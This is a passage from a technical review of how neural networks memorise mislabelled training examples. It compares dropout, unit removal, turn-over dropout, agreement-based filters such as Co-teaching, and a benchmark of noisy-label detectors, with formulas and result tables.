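Networks also forget images they never trained on. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, compared test predictions from each epoch $e$ with those from the last epoch $E$. The forget fraction $F_e$ is the share of test images that the network gets right at epoch $e$ but wrong at the end. If $L_e$ is the share that changes from wrong to right, then

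$$\text{acc}(E)=\text{acc}(e)+L_e-F_e$$

For example, test accuracy can rise from 70% to 75% because the network starts classifying 9% of the images correctly and starts misclassifying another 4% that it previously got right. The accuracy curve shows only the net gain of 5 percentage points.

Stern and Weinshall found such losses in every network they tested, even without added label noise and while test accuracy was rising. The networks had classified many of the lost images correctly for a large part of training, so those correct classifications weren't just momentary lucky guesses. The forget fraction was larger for larger networks on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it was largest when the network trained on only 10% of the data. In theory, both conditions increase overfitting. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, call the effect local overfitting, because performance gets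 worse only in certain regions of the input space.

When many training labels are wrong, test accuracy sometimes rises, falls while the network fits the wrong labels, and then rises again. During the second rise, the network mostly corrects its predictions on different test images from those it began to misclassify during the fall. Fitting the wrong labels therefore seems to do lasting damage to some test predictions, even when overall accuracy recovers.

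Memorising one image's label could affect how the network classifies correctly labelled training images as well as test images. If so, some forgetting events in those training images may occur because the network is memorising the labels of nearby images.

Stern and Weinshall recovered part of the loss by averaging the final network's predictions with those from selected earlier epochs. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet, and from 56.9% to 67.0% on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. They chose the epochs and their weights using labelled held-out images, which a search for memorised training examples doesn't require.

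## Perturbing one network with dropout and by removing units

Once a network fits every training label, its ordinary predictions for memorised and generalised examples look the same, but disturbing the network may still reveal a difference. If a prediction depends on a few units used for only one example, random damage should change it more easily than a prediction that relies on patterns shared by many examples. Leaving dropout on after training is an easy way to cause such damage.

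### How dropout gives a set of predictions

On each pass, dropout switches off a new random selection of units, known as a mask. If $p_t$ is the probability of a certain class on pass $t$, Gal and Ghahramani compute the average and the variance over $T$ passes as

$$\bar p=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad s^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^2-\bar p^{\,2}$$

They used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. One can also ignore the probabilities and count how many passes differ from the most common prediction.

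Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define a third measure for their ensembles, which also works for dropout passes. With $M$ predictions $p_m$ and their average $p_E$, the disagreement is

$$D=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_E)=M\Big(H(p_E)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)\Big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $H$ is entropy, which is largest when a prediction is evenly split between the classes. $D$ is zero if all the predictions are identical, even if each one is a 50:50 guess.

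The table compares the three measures on invented photographs that could be a cat or a dog.

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" on five passes | Average | Standard deviation | Passes outvoted | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Fragile prediction | 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.95, 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Ambiguous animal | 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.47, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.003 |

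Counting classes makes the ambiguous animal look the least stable, because tiny changes move its prediction across the boundary. The fragile prediction looks the least stable under the standard deviation and $D$. The choice of measure therefore affects which examples seem memorised.

### Why dropout passes vary less than separate networks

Because dropout passes share one set of trained weights, they show only part of the possible variation. If $W$ stands for the weights that a training run produces, the total variance over runs and masks splits into two parts:

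$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=\mathbb E_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(p\mid W)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb E[p\mid W]\big)$$

Passes through one network estimate only the variance inside the first term, for one value of $W$. They can't estimate the second term, the variation between runs. If the seed led the network to an unusual solution, all its passes share that solution, so adding more passes doesn't help.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured how often other networks' predictions differed from those of a reference network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Dropout versions of the reference network made predictions similar to its own. Networks trained from other random initialisations differed more at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

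Dropout passes can also agree on inputs unlike the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added networks to the ensemble, its average prediction quickly became less certain. Adding dropout passes had much less effect, and some letters still received confident predictions.

The two methods should therefore respond to a wrong label at different times. Separate networks disagree while only some of them have fitted the label, but dropout passes through any one of them may all agree. Once every network has fitted the label, the networks no longer disagree, but dropout passes can still vary because the masks disturb the network.

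### Uncertainty has other causes

The argument for using dropout depends on memorised predictions being fragile. Even if they are, a prediction can be fragile without being memorised. Gal and Ghahramani gave a trained digit classifier 12 images of a "1", each rotated further than the last. Its answer changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7, and its outputs varied widely between dropout passes for images in the middle of the sequence. They varied because the rotated images were unfamiliar. The network had not trained on these images, so it couldn't have memorised their labels.

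An ambiguous training image can have the same effect. If a digit looks like both a 4 and a 9, removing a few units may switch the network's answer between them, even when the network would give the same range of answers without that image in its training set. Tests must compare examples known to be memorised with others to connect the spread with memorisation.

### Removing units from networks trained on random labels

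Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how fragile whole networks are. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different shares of the labels shuffled. They then set units to zero one after another, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks with true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise to all the units gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

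Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network needs. Among 200 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, the five that generalised best tolerated the loss of units better than the five that generalised worst. But the networks' learning rates also differed, which may explain the differences in both generalisation and tolerance.

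These results measure accuracy over the whole training set, so they don't show whether a network trained on both correct and wrong labels stops fitting the wrong ones first.

### Training with dropout changes what there is to measure

A network trained with dropout can protect a memorised label by storing it in several places. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network will make just enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. For example, if three units each hold a copy, a 20% dropout rate removes all three in 0.8% of passes, but a 60% rate removes them all in 22%.

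When networks were trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, those trained on random labels lost little accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the training rate, then lost it quickly. Networks trained on true labels kept much more of their accuracy beyond that point. Dropout passes at prediction time usually use the training rate, so they remove only about as many units as a network has learned to tolerate, even when it has memorised its labels. A higher rate at prediction time might separate memorised from generalised examples better.

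Dropout also hinders memorisation, as Arpit and colleagues found with random labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when 10% of ImageNet labels were wrong, dropout lowered a vision transformer's training accuracy on the wrong labels. Adding dropout to measure memorisation may therefore change the result.

### Removing units until one prediction changes

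Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested fragility for single examples. They trained a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For each of 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled images, they searched for the units that mattered most to its prediction:

1. Use gradients to estimate which unit's removal would most increase the loss on this image while keeping the average loss on other training images low.
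2. Set that unit to zero. In a convolutional layer, this means a whole filter.
3. Repeat until the network predicts a different class, and count the units removed.

They averaged the prediction over five noisy copies of the image, because a search like this can otherwise find tiny changes that would flip almost any prediction.

Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Accuracy on the rest of the training set also stayed about 10% higher after removing the units for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a correctly labelled one. The number of units removed detected wrong labels with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the time at which the network learned each example and 0.93 for second-split forgetting time.

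This supports the fragility hypothesis at complete fit. But dropout could easily miss a difference that the targeted search finds, because it removes units at random. At a dropout rate of 50%, a mask removes all five units in a given set in about 3% of passes, and at 10% it does so in only 0.001%. Random masks also remove many other units, which adds variation unrelated to the stored label.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports a test closer to random perturbation. It measures how much the loss on each image varies under small changes to the weights of an Inception network trained on ImageNet with 1,000 wrong labels. The variance averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and it identified the mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.958. The proposed explanation is that only a narrow range of weights fits a wrong label, while shared features support a correct one over a wider range.

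Correctly labelled but unusual images can be fragile too. *FairDropout* (2025) applied the unit-removal test to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where blond men are a small minority. Predictions for minority-group images changed after fewer units were removed than predictions for other images did, which suggests that the network had memorised many of the minority-group images.

Evidence from language models agrees but is less direct. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) kept dropout active during inference in 19 models and found that accuracy fell sharply on memory tasks but hardly changed on reasoning tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in more than memorisation, and neither shows whether a model memorised a particular training example. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026)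 found that added noise disturbed a model's internal processing more for memorised text sequences than for others.

### Whether memorisation sits in the last layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested in three ways whether networks store memorised labels in their last layers, and concluded that memorisation is usually spread over many layers. Stephenson and colleagues had found that mislabelled images became separable by their wrong labels only in the last few layers. If memorised labels were stored there, it would make sense to apply dropout only to those layers.

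They first compared the gradients from correct and wrong labels. The wrong labels made up 10% of the data but contributed about as much to the gradients as all the correct ones, and no layer stood out. The two sets of gradients also pointed in strongly opposed directions for most of the time the network was fitting the wrong labels. But large gradients in a layer don't prove that it stores anything. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the training signal for memorised text went to a model's input embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers. Yet removing the most affected weights there damaged ordinary text prediction just as much as memorisation.

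The second test reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. The network had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels before epoch 30, but resetting its final layers to their weights from before then hardly reduced its accuracy on those labels. The layers that mattered most depended on the network design and were similar for correct and wrong labels.

In the third test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels. If the network doesn't recover the wrong labels, that doesn't show the other layers lacked this information, because the retrained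 layer may have reached a different solution.

These results are hard to reconcile with Stephenson and colleagues' experiment, in which resetting one late layer restored most of the lost test accuracy. The conflict may come from the different networks and data the two groups used, since the important layers also varied within the newer study. The two groups' measurements also differ, and wrong labels may become visible in the last layers because small changes in earlier layers add up there.

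Individual units need not specialise in memorisation either. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorised wrong answers to arithmetic problems. One neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges, but its output dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 for one memorised problem in those ranges. Restoring such neurons' earlier outputs sharply reduced memorisation and barely affected other answers. The models had stored exceptions in neurons that they also used for general computation, so deleting those neurons could damage both.

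### Example-tied dropout

Maini, Mozer and colleagues use example-tied dropout to try to direct memorisation to chosen units during training, rather than search for it afterwards. They keep a fixed share of the units in each layer, the generalisation units, on throughout training. They also give each example a small set of memorisation units, which are on only when that example is in the batch. After training, they switch off all the memorisation units.

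The table shows accuracy before and after that last step, with 10% wrong labels. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Training images with wrong labels | Training images with correct labels | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

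Almost all the wrong labels disappear, and test accuracy rises slightly. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels after 50 epochs, so a network that memorises wrong labels more slowly can still memorise them eventually.

Most of the images without planted label errors that the network then got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the dataset. A changed prediction is therefore a sign of memorisation in general, and doesn't show whether an example has a planted error or is rare.

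The separation isn't complete. On CIFAR-10, the generalisation units probably still stored something about individual training images, because they reached 90.8% accuracy on correctly labelled training images and 82.7% on test images. The two figures should be about equal if the units held only what carries over to new images. Enlarging the units' share of each layer from 10% to 60% raised accuracy on correct labels from 84.2% to 93.0%, but it also raised the share of wrong labels they reproduced from 2.9% to 4.9%.

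*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied the idea to a language model trained on short stories, some of them repeated. Without the memorisation units, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, but its loss on the repeated stories rose sharply.

### Turn-over dropout

Turn-over dropout comes closer to the memorisation score, because it gives each example a part of the network that never trains on it directly. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, introduced the method. Each example $z$ gets a random mask $m(z)$ that switches off half the units whenever the network trains on $z$, and the mask stays the same throughout training. The flipped mask $\tilde m(z)$ switches on exactly the other half. After training, two passes give the score

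$$\hat I(z)=L\big(f^{\tilde m(z)},z\big)-L\big(f^{m(z)},z\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the example's given label. Suppose a dog has the wrong label "cat". If the half that trained on it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the score is 2.30 − 0.11 = 2.19. For a correctly labelled dog with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 for "dog", it is only 0.04. All the scores come from a single trained network, and the program can regenerate the masks from a seed instead of storing them.

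Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language model they trained to classify film reviews. The loss on training reviews under their own masks fell as usual, but under the flipped masks it stayed close to the loss on test reviews. So on average, the flipped half behaved as if it hadn't trained on the example.

In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) used the method to estimate memorisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they gave 20,000 MNIST images random labels, those images had higher scores than the rest. With the original labels, most scores were low and a few were high, as Feldman's account of rare subpopulations would predict. They also trained networks on either low-scoring or high-scoring CIFAR-10 images. Training on the high-scoring images substantially improved accuracy on the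 low-scoring ones, but training on the low-scoring images had little effect on accuracy on the high-scoring ones. This fits the idea that low-scoring images contain common patterns, which a network can also learn from other images.

The flipped half is not the same as a network trained without the example. Other examples have masks that overlap both halves, so when training on $z$ changes one half, it also changes the updates that those examples make to the other. Some of $z$'s influence can therefore reach the flipped half, and more does if early layers have no masks. Kobayashi and colleagues left masks out of an image classifier's early layers because masking every layer made training unstable, and accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 86.2%. Adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. Liu and colleagues masked all the layers and used the resulting network only to score examples, so its scores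 may not match what a normally trained network memorises.

Neither group compared its scores with those from networks retrained without the example. The higher scores for random labels show that the method detects strong memorisation, but they don't show how accurate it is for a particular image, especially a correctly labelled one with a moderate score.

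## Experiments that use agreement to find and remove mislabelled examples

If predictions disagree mainly on memorised labels, a filter based on disagreement should remove label errors from a training set, and a network trained on the remaining examples should do better on test images. Lee and Chung tested this on datasets with planted errors. Test accuracy is an indirect measure of such a filter because it also depends on how many correct examples the filter removes and how much those examples would have helped training.

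### Keeping examples whose loss stays small

Lee and Chung start from an existing idea, which is to train only on small-loss examples. Some of these have wrong labels, especially when errors are common, so they add a condition: an example must have a small loss under several different predictions. The procedure is:

1. Train on the whole training set, including the wrong labels, for a warm-up of 10 epochs.
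2. Draw a batch and compute each example's loss under $M$ different predictions, usually five.
3. For each prediction $m$, make a list $S_m$ of the small-loss examples. If 40% of the labels in the dataset are wrong, these are the 60% of the batch with the lowest loss.
4. Update the weights using only the examples on every list, $S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_M$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until epoch 200.

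The table shows an invented batch of five examples with three predictions. Two of the five labels are wrong, so each list has three examples.

| Example | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Lists it is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog, correct label | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Typical cat, correct label | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Rare breed of dog, correct label | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 |
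| Truck labelled "ship" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 |

Only the typical dog and the typical cat are on all three lists. Each mislabelled example is on one list, so a filter that used a single prediction could have kept it. The filter that requires all three lists also rejects the rare breed, whose label is correct.

The loss measures how far a prediction is from the label, so the filter can reject an example even when all the predictions agree. If every prediction for the mislabelled dog were a confident "dog", the loss would be large for each one, and a single prediction would be enough to reject the example. The extra predictions matter only for examples whose loss is small for some predictions and large for others. To see what they add, we need to compare the method with the same procedure at $M=1$.

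### Networks, dropout passes and epochs compared

Lee and Chung tried three sources of predictions. In the network version, five networks warm up separately from different seeds, then all train on the examples on every network's list. In the dropout version, the predictions come from five passes through one network with dropout left on. That network also adds random noise to its input image, which may add to the variation between passes. In the epoch version, the program keeps an example only if it is on the lists from the current epoch and the previous four.

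The table gives the test accuracy at the end of training on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs.

| Noise | One prediction | Dropout passes | Networks | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 84.96% | 85.42% | 86.72% | 88.18% |
| 60% symmetric | 73.99% | 76.73% | 79.61% | 80.38% |
| 20% asymmetric | 85.02% | 85.44% | 86.90% | 88.86% |
| 40% asymmetric | 78.84% | 80.74% | 84.01% | 86.36% |

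Ordinary training with 60% symmetric noise peaked at 65.06% accuracy and ended at 41.91%. The same network reached 90.59% with the original labels. Most of the improvement therefore comes from selecting small-loss examples, while requiring several lists to agree adds between 0.4 and 7.5 percentage points.

Dropout adds the least in every row, which fits the earlier finding that dropout passes through one network are much more alike than separately trained networks. If the five lists are nearly identical, requiring an example to be on all of them removes few examples.

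The epoch version did best and takes the least computation. It needs only one prediction per example in each epoch, and it stores lists of examples instead of old networks. The dropout version needs five predictions per example, and the network version requires training five networks.

Part of the epoch version's lead may be unrelated to memorisation. The filter ranks examples within a batch, so an example's place on a list depends partly on the other examples in that batch. The five networks all rank the same batch, as do the five dropout passes. In the epoch version, each list comes from a different random batch, so an example near the cut-off will sometimes be left off a list by chance.

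Lee and Chung also ran a variant of the epoch version that ranks the whole training set at once. It did about as well as the original at 20% noise. It reached 79.13% at 60% symmetric noise, slightly below the network version, and 84.56% at 40% asymmetric noise, slightly above it. So it isn't clear that epochs are a better source of predictions than networks when many labels are wrong.

### Why the filter has to start early

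The warm-up must be long enough for the network to learn common patterns but end before it has fitted the wrong labels. Once networks fit the training set completely, the loss on every training label is close to zero in each network and at each recent epoch, so a wrong label can be on every list as easily as a correct one.

Starting early also helps keep the network from reaching that stage. A label that the filter rejects has no effect on the weights, so the network can keep predicting "dog" for a dog labelled "cat", and the loss on that label stays large. If the wrong label passes the filter for several epochs, training lowers its loss and makes it more likely to pass again.

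Zhang and colleagues also tested the current loss alongside wrong events and forgetting events, and it quickly became less useful as training continued. When they used it to separate clean labels from wrong ones after one epoch, the final network reached 78.2% test accuracy, compared with 68.8% when they did so after eight epochs. Their network was pretrained on other images, so it may have fitted the wrong labels sooner than one that starts from random weights.

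Starting early also has a drawback, because the filter rejects many harder, correctly labelled images that the network hasn't yet learned. Lee and Chung expected the filter to accept these images later, as the network learned more patterns from the examples it kept. The share of correctly labelled examples in training did rise sharply over the first 50 epochs. They used a warm-up of 10 epochs for their main network and 30 for a ResNet, but they didn't vary its length for a given network in their ablation study.

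### Too many lists and an unknown noise rate

Requiring agreement over more epochs helps only up to a point. With 60% symmetric noise, final accuracy rose from 73.99% with one list to 79.73% with three and 80.38% with five, then stayed level up to nine. When Lee and Chung required an example to be on the list in every epoch since the start of training, accuracy fell to 71.63%, lower than with one list.

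The reason is that a filter using all past epochs permanently excludes any example missing from even one list, so the set of usable examples can only shrink. With five lists, an image the network learns at epoch 20 can join the training examples a few epochs later. The images a network learns late include rare ones with correct labels as well as mislabelled ones, and the filter using all past epochs removes both.

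The filter also needs the number of wrong labels, which sets the length of each list. Lee and Chung assumed that the noise rate was known, which it usually isn't for real data. The ensemble detector of Shwartz and colleagues estimates the rate from the learning pace, but the estimate can be far too low when real errors follow a pattern.

The co-teaching method (*Co-teaching*, 2018) has the same requirement. It trains two networks at once and, in each batch, trains each one on the examples that have a small loss in the other. The networks start from different random weights and make somewhat different errors, so a wrong label that one network has fitted may still have a large loss in the other.

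Lee and Chung tested both methods with an assumed noise rate that was off by a tenth. With 60% symmetric noise, assuming a rate of 54% lowered Co-teaching's accuracy from 75.01% to 70.47% and the epoch version's from 80.38% to 77.98%. Underestimating the noise makes each list longer and lets in more wrong labels. Requiring agreement removes some of them, so the epoch version loses less accuracy.

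### Wrong labels on look-alike images

With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the epoch version led Co-teaching by 6.8 percentage points. The advantage nearly disappears under semantic noise (see table), where the most uncertain images are mislabelled as classes they resemble.

| Data and semantic noise | Co-teaching | Epoch version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 83.53% | 84.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 76.61% | 75.52% |
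| CIFAR-100, 20% | 58.45% | 58.75% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 52.96% | 52.58% |

For this test, Lee and Chung required agreement over ten epochs instead of five, to make the filter more cautious. They attribute the weak result to the wrong labels being similar to one another. A network can learn such errors as a pattern instead of memorising them, as with the clothing pictures that annotators regularly mislabel, so the loss on these examples can stay small in every epoch.

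The filter gained little over Co-teaching on semantic noise, although this noise should have suited it in one respect. A filter based on small losses tends to remove difficult images. With random noise, this also removes many correct labels, but with semantic noise the images with the most uncertain predictions were exactly the mislabelled ones. The resemblance between the wrong labels seems to have mattered more than this advantage.

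Images from outside the dataset also left little room for improvement, but for a different reason. When Lee and Chung replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet pictures of other things, ordinary training still reached 85.90% accuracy, compared with 86.99% for Co-teaching and 86.63% for the epoch version. Memorising labels for unrelated pictures may do little harm to a network's accuracy on the test set.

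### Agreement or a stricter cut

Another possible explanation for the gains from requiring agreement is that the network trains on fewer examples, because each one must be on five lists instead of one. In the invented batch above, each list has three examples, but only two are on every list. Choosing the two examples with the smallest losses under any one of the three predictions would have kept the same two.

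Lee and Chung's test of the noise rate shows that a stricter cut alone can raise accuracy. With 60% symmetric noise and an assumed rate of 66%, each list contains 34% of the batch instead of 40%. This change raised the accuracy of Co-teaching from 75.01% to 79.15%. The epoch version reached 79.34% at the same setting, so its lead over Co-teaching shrank from 5.4 points to 0.2.

This suggests that much of the benefit at 60% symmetric noise comes from training on fewer, safer examples rather than from agreement itself, but Lee and Chung didn't test this. A test would compare the full method with a single-prediction filter whose list is cut in every epoch to the size of the intersection. If that filter did as well as the full method, agreement would have added nothing.

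The evidence from other kinds of noise favours agreement more. With the stricter cut, the epoch version still beat Co-teaching by 2.3 points at 20% symmetric noise, 2.6 at 20% asymmetric noise and 4.7 at 40% asymmetric noise. But the set sizes don't match in these comparisons either, since the intersection could be much smaller than the list Co-teaching used.

The same problem affects two other results. Lee and Chung show that the intersection always contained a higher share of correct labels than the current list alone, but shortening the current list would probably have raised that share too. Dropout may have come last among the three versions because its lists overlap most, which makes its cut the least strict.

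### Training on examples where networks disagree

Some methods instead train on the examples where two networks disagree. *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (2017) proposes training two networks and updating them only on examples for which they predict different classes. An example's label then affects how the weights change, but not whether they do. If a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", both networks soon predict "dog", so they agree and are not updated on the wrong label.

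Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that training only on examples where two networks disagree gives little protection against wrong labels by itself. They combined this rule with Co-teaching to make Co-teaching+. Both networks predict the class of each example in a batch, and the program keeps only the examples on which they disagree. Each network then selects the examples with the smallest loss from that group for the other network to train on.

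They compared the methods on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The table gives the test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 35.56% | 36.28% | 45.60% | 47.73% |
| 50% symmetric | 19.58% | 22.61% | 37.09% | 41.19% |
| 45% pairflip | 26.14% | 26.10% | 27.41% | 26.54% |

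Adding the disagreement rule to Co-teaching helped with symmetric noise but not with pairflip noise. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to keeping the two networks different. In an experiment on MNIST, the networks in Co-teaching gradually came to make the same predictions, so they could no longer correct each other's mistakes. Networks trained only on the examples they disagreed about stayed different.

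Co-teaching+ and Lee and Chung's method favour nearly opposite examples. When two networks predict different classes, at most one of them matches the label, so the other will often have a large loss and the example will fail a test that requires agreement. The results need not contradict each other, because the methods use disagreement for different purposes. Lee and Chung use it to judge whether a label is correct, while Co-teaching+ judges labels by their loss and uses disagreement to keep the networks from becoming copies of each other.

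The hypothesis about memorisation may help explain why Decoupling does badly. If networks fit wrong labels at different times, the examples they disagree on should include many wrong labels that only one network has fitted, and Decoupling trains on all of these examples. The results also raise a doubt about Lee and Chung's network version, in which all five networks train on the same filtered examples after the warm-up. Those networks may become more alike, as the networks in Co-teaching do, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

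### Averaging predictions instead of requiring agreement

A rule that requires every prediction to agree can reject a correct label because of one bad epoch. Averaging the predictions is less sensitive to this. Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), in *SELF*, keep a running average of a network's predictions from different points in training. With $\hat z_j$ as the new prediction for an example and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1, the average is

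$$\bar z_j=\alpha\,\bar z_{j-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat z_j$$

If the class with the highest average differs from the given label, the method removes the label and continues training. It repeats this in rounds and checks the original labels each time, so a correct label removed in one round can return in the next.

Their reason for averaging is close to Lee and Chung's hypothesis. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "tiger", training on the other cats moves the network's prediction towards "cat", while training on the wrong label moves it back towards "tiger", so the prediction fluctuates. However, the filter checks whether the averaged prediction matches the label, so an image whose prediction fluctuates will still pass if its average favours the given label.

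Averaging the predictions made a difference only when most of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, filtering by the current prediction gave 57.40% test accuracy and filtering by the averaged prediction gave 69.91%. At 40% noise, the current prediction gave 93.77% and the averaged one 93.70%. The method also uses a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the first one's. At 40% noise, this copy reached 93.70% without any filtering, which left the filter little to improve.

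Nguyen and colleagues remove the labels of flagged examples but keep the images. The network trains on these unlabelled images by matching its predictions to those of the averaged copy. When they removed the images as well, accuracy at 80% noise fell from 69.91% to 59.98%. How a method treats flagged examples can therefore matter almost as much as how it chooses them.

### A benchmark of ways to detect wrong labels

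Test accuracy mixes the quality of a detector with the effects of everything else in a training method. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, measured detection separately. They describe each detector by three choices:

- whether the predictions for an example come from a network that trained on it or from one that didn't
- how to measure the mismatch between a prediction and the label
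- how to combine the predictions from different epochs into one score

Each detector ranks the examples by how suspicious they are and flags the most suspicious ones, as many as there are wrong labels. Its error is the share of wrong labels it misses. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong and a detector misses 17.7% of them. It flags 10,000 examples, of which 8,230 are mislabelled and 1,770 are false alarms. At this cut-off, the number of missed wrong labels always equals the number of false alarms. Flagging 10,000 examples at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels.

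The detector that did well most consistently averages the network's probabilities over all $E$ epochs, then computes a margin. If $p_{i,k}^{(t)}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $i$ at epoch $t$, and $y_i$ is the given label, the score is

$$\bar p_{i,k}=\frac1E\sum_{t=1}^{E}p_{i,k}^{(t)},\qquad s_i=\max_{k\neq y_i}\log\bar p_{i,k}-\log\bar p_{i,y_i}$$

A positive score means that, on average, the network preferred some other class.

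On CIFAR-100 with 20% pairflip noise, this detector missed 17.7% of the wrong labels, while the loss at the last epoch missed 49.3%. The two detectors differ in both the measure and the averaging, and we can separate the two effects using the full results.

| Measure | Last epoch only | Probabilities averaged over epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 49.3% missed | 41.4% missed |
| Margin | 29.6% missed | 17.7% missed |

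Averaging reduces the misses by 8 points with the loss and by 12 with the margin. Switching from the loss to the margin reduces them more, by 20 to 24 points.

For example, suppose the network gives a correctly labelled but difficult leopard a probability of 0.30 for "leopard" and at most 0.10 for any other class. It gives a tiger mislabelled "lion" a probability of 0.40 for "lion" and 0.55 for "tiger". The leopard looks more suspicious by loss, at 1.20 against 0.92 for the tiger. The tiger is correctly ranked as more suspicious by margin, at 0.32 against −1.10 for the leopard. Under pairflip noise, mislabelled images often have one strong rival class like this.

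With symmetric noise, the choice made less difference. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the last-epoch loss missed 9.0% of the wrong labels and the averaged margin missed 7.2%.

The wrong-event count, which measures mismatch with the label rather than instability, did just as well on the CIFAR-100 pairflip test, with 17.7% missed. Using only the first epoch in which the network predicted the label was worse, with 25.8% missed. Pickler and colleagues explain that predictions fluctuate, so a network may predict a wrong label once by chance long before it has fitted that label.

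Predictions from networks that hadn't trained on an example were usually less useful for finding wrong labels. On the same test, the margin averaged over epochs missed 22.2% of the wrong labels when the predictions came from a network that had trained on those examples, and 35.5% when they came from networks that hadn't. Each of the networks that hadn't had less training data, and scores from different networks may not be comparable.

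Errors by real annotators were harder to find, and no detector was best on every dataset. In two versions of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, the averaged margin missed 12.6% of the errors when 40% of the labels were wrong and 23.4% when 9% were wrong. It missed 28.4% on Clothing1M and 35.1% on Food-101N, a collection of food photographs.

The benchmark supports using predictions from the whole of training instead of only the last epoch, but it provides little evidence about disagreement. Pickler and colleagues didn't test forgetting counts, dropout passes, ensembles trained from several seeds, or Lee and Chung's rule that an example must have a small loss in several epochs.

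### When wrong labels are rare

Most of these experiments use datasets in which at least a fifth of the labels are wrong. Carefully labelled datasets contain far fewer errors, so a smaller share of the same detector's flags would be right. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 900 wrong labels and 4,950 correct ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

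In general, if a share $\pi$ of the labels is wrong, $d$ is the share of wrong labels that the detector finds and $f$ the share of correct labels that it flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

About 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct at a noise rate of 20%. At a noise rate of 1%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for even half of its flags to be correct.

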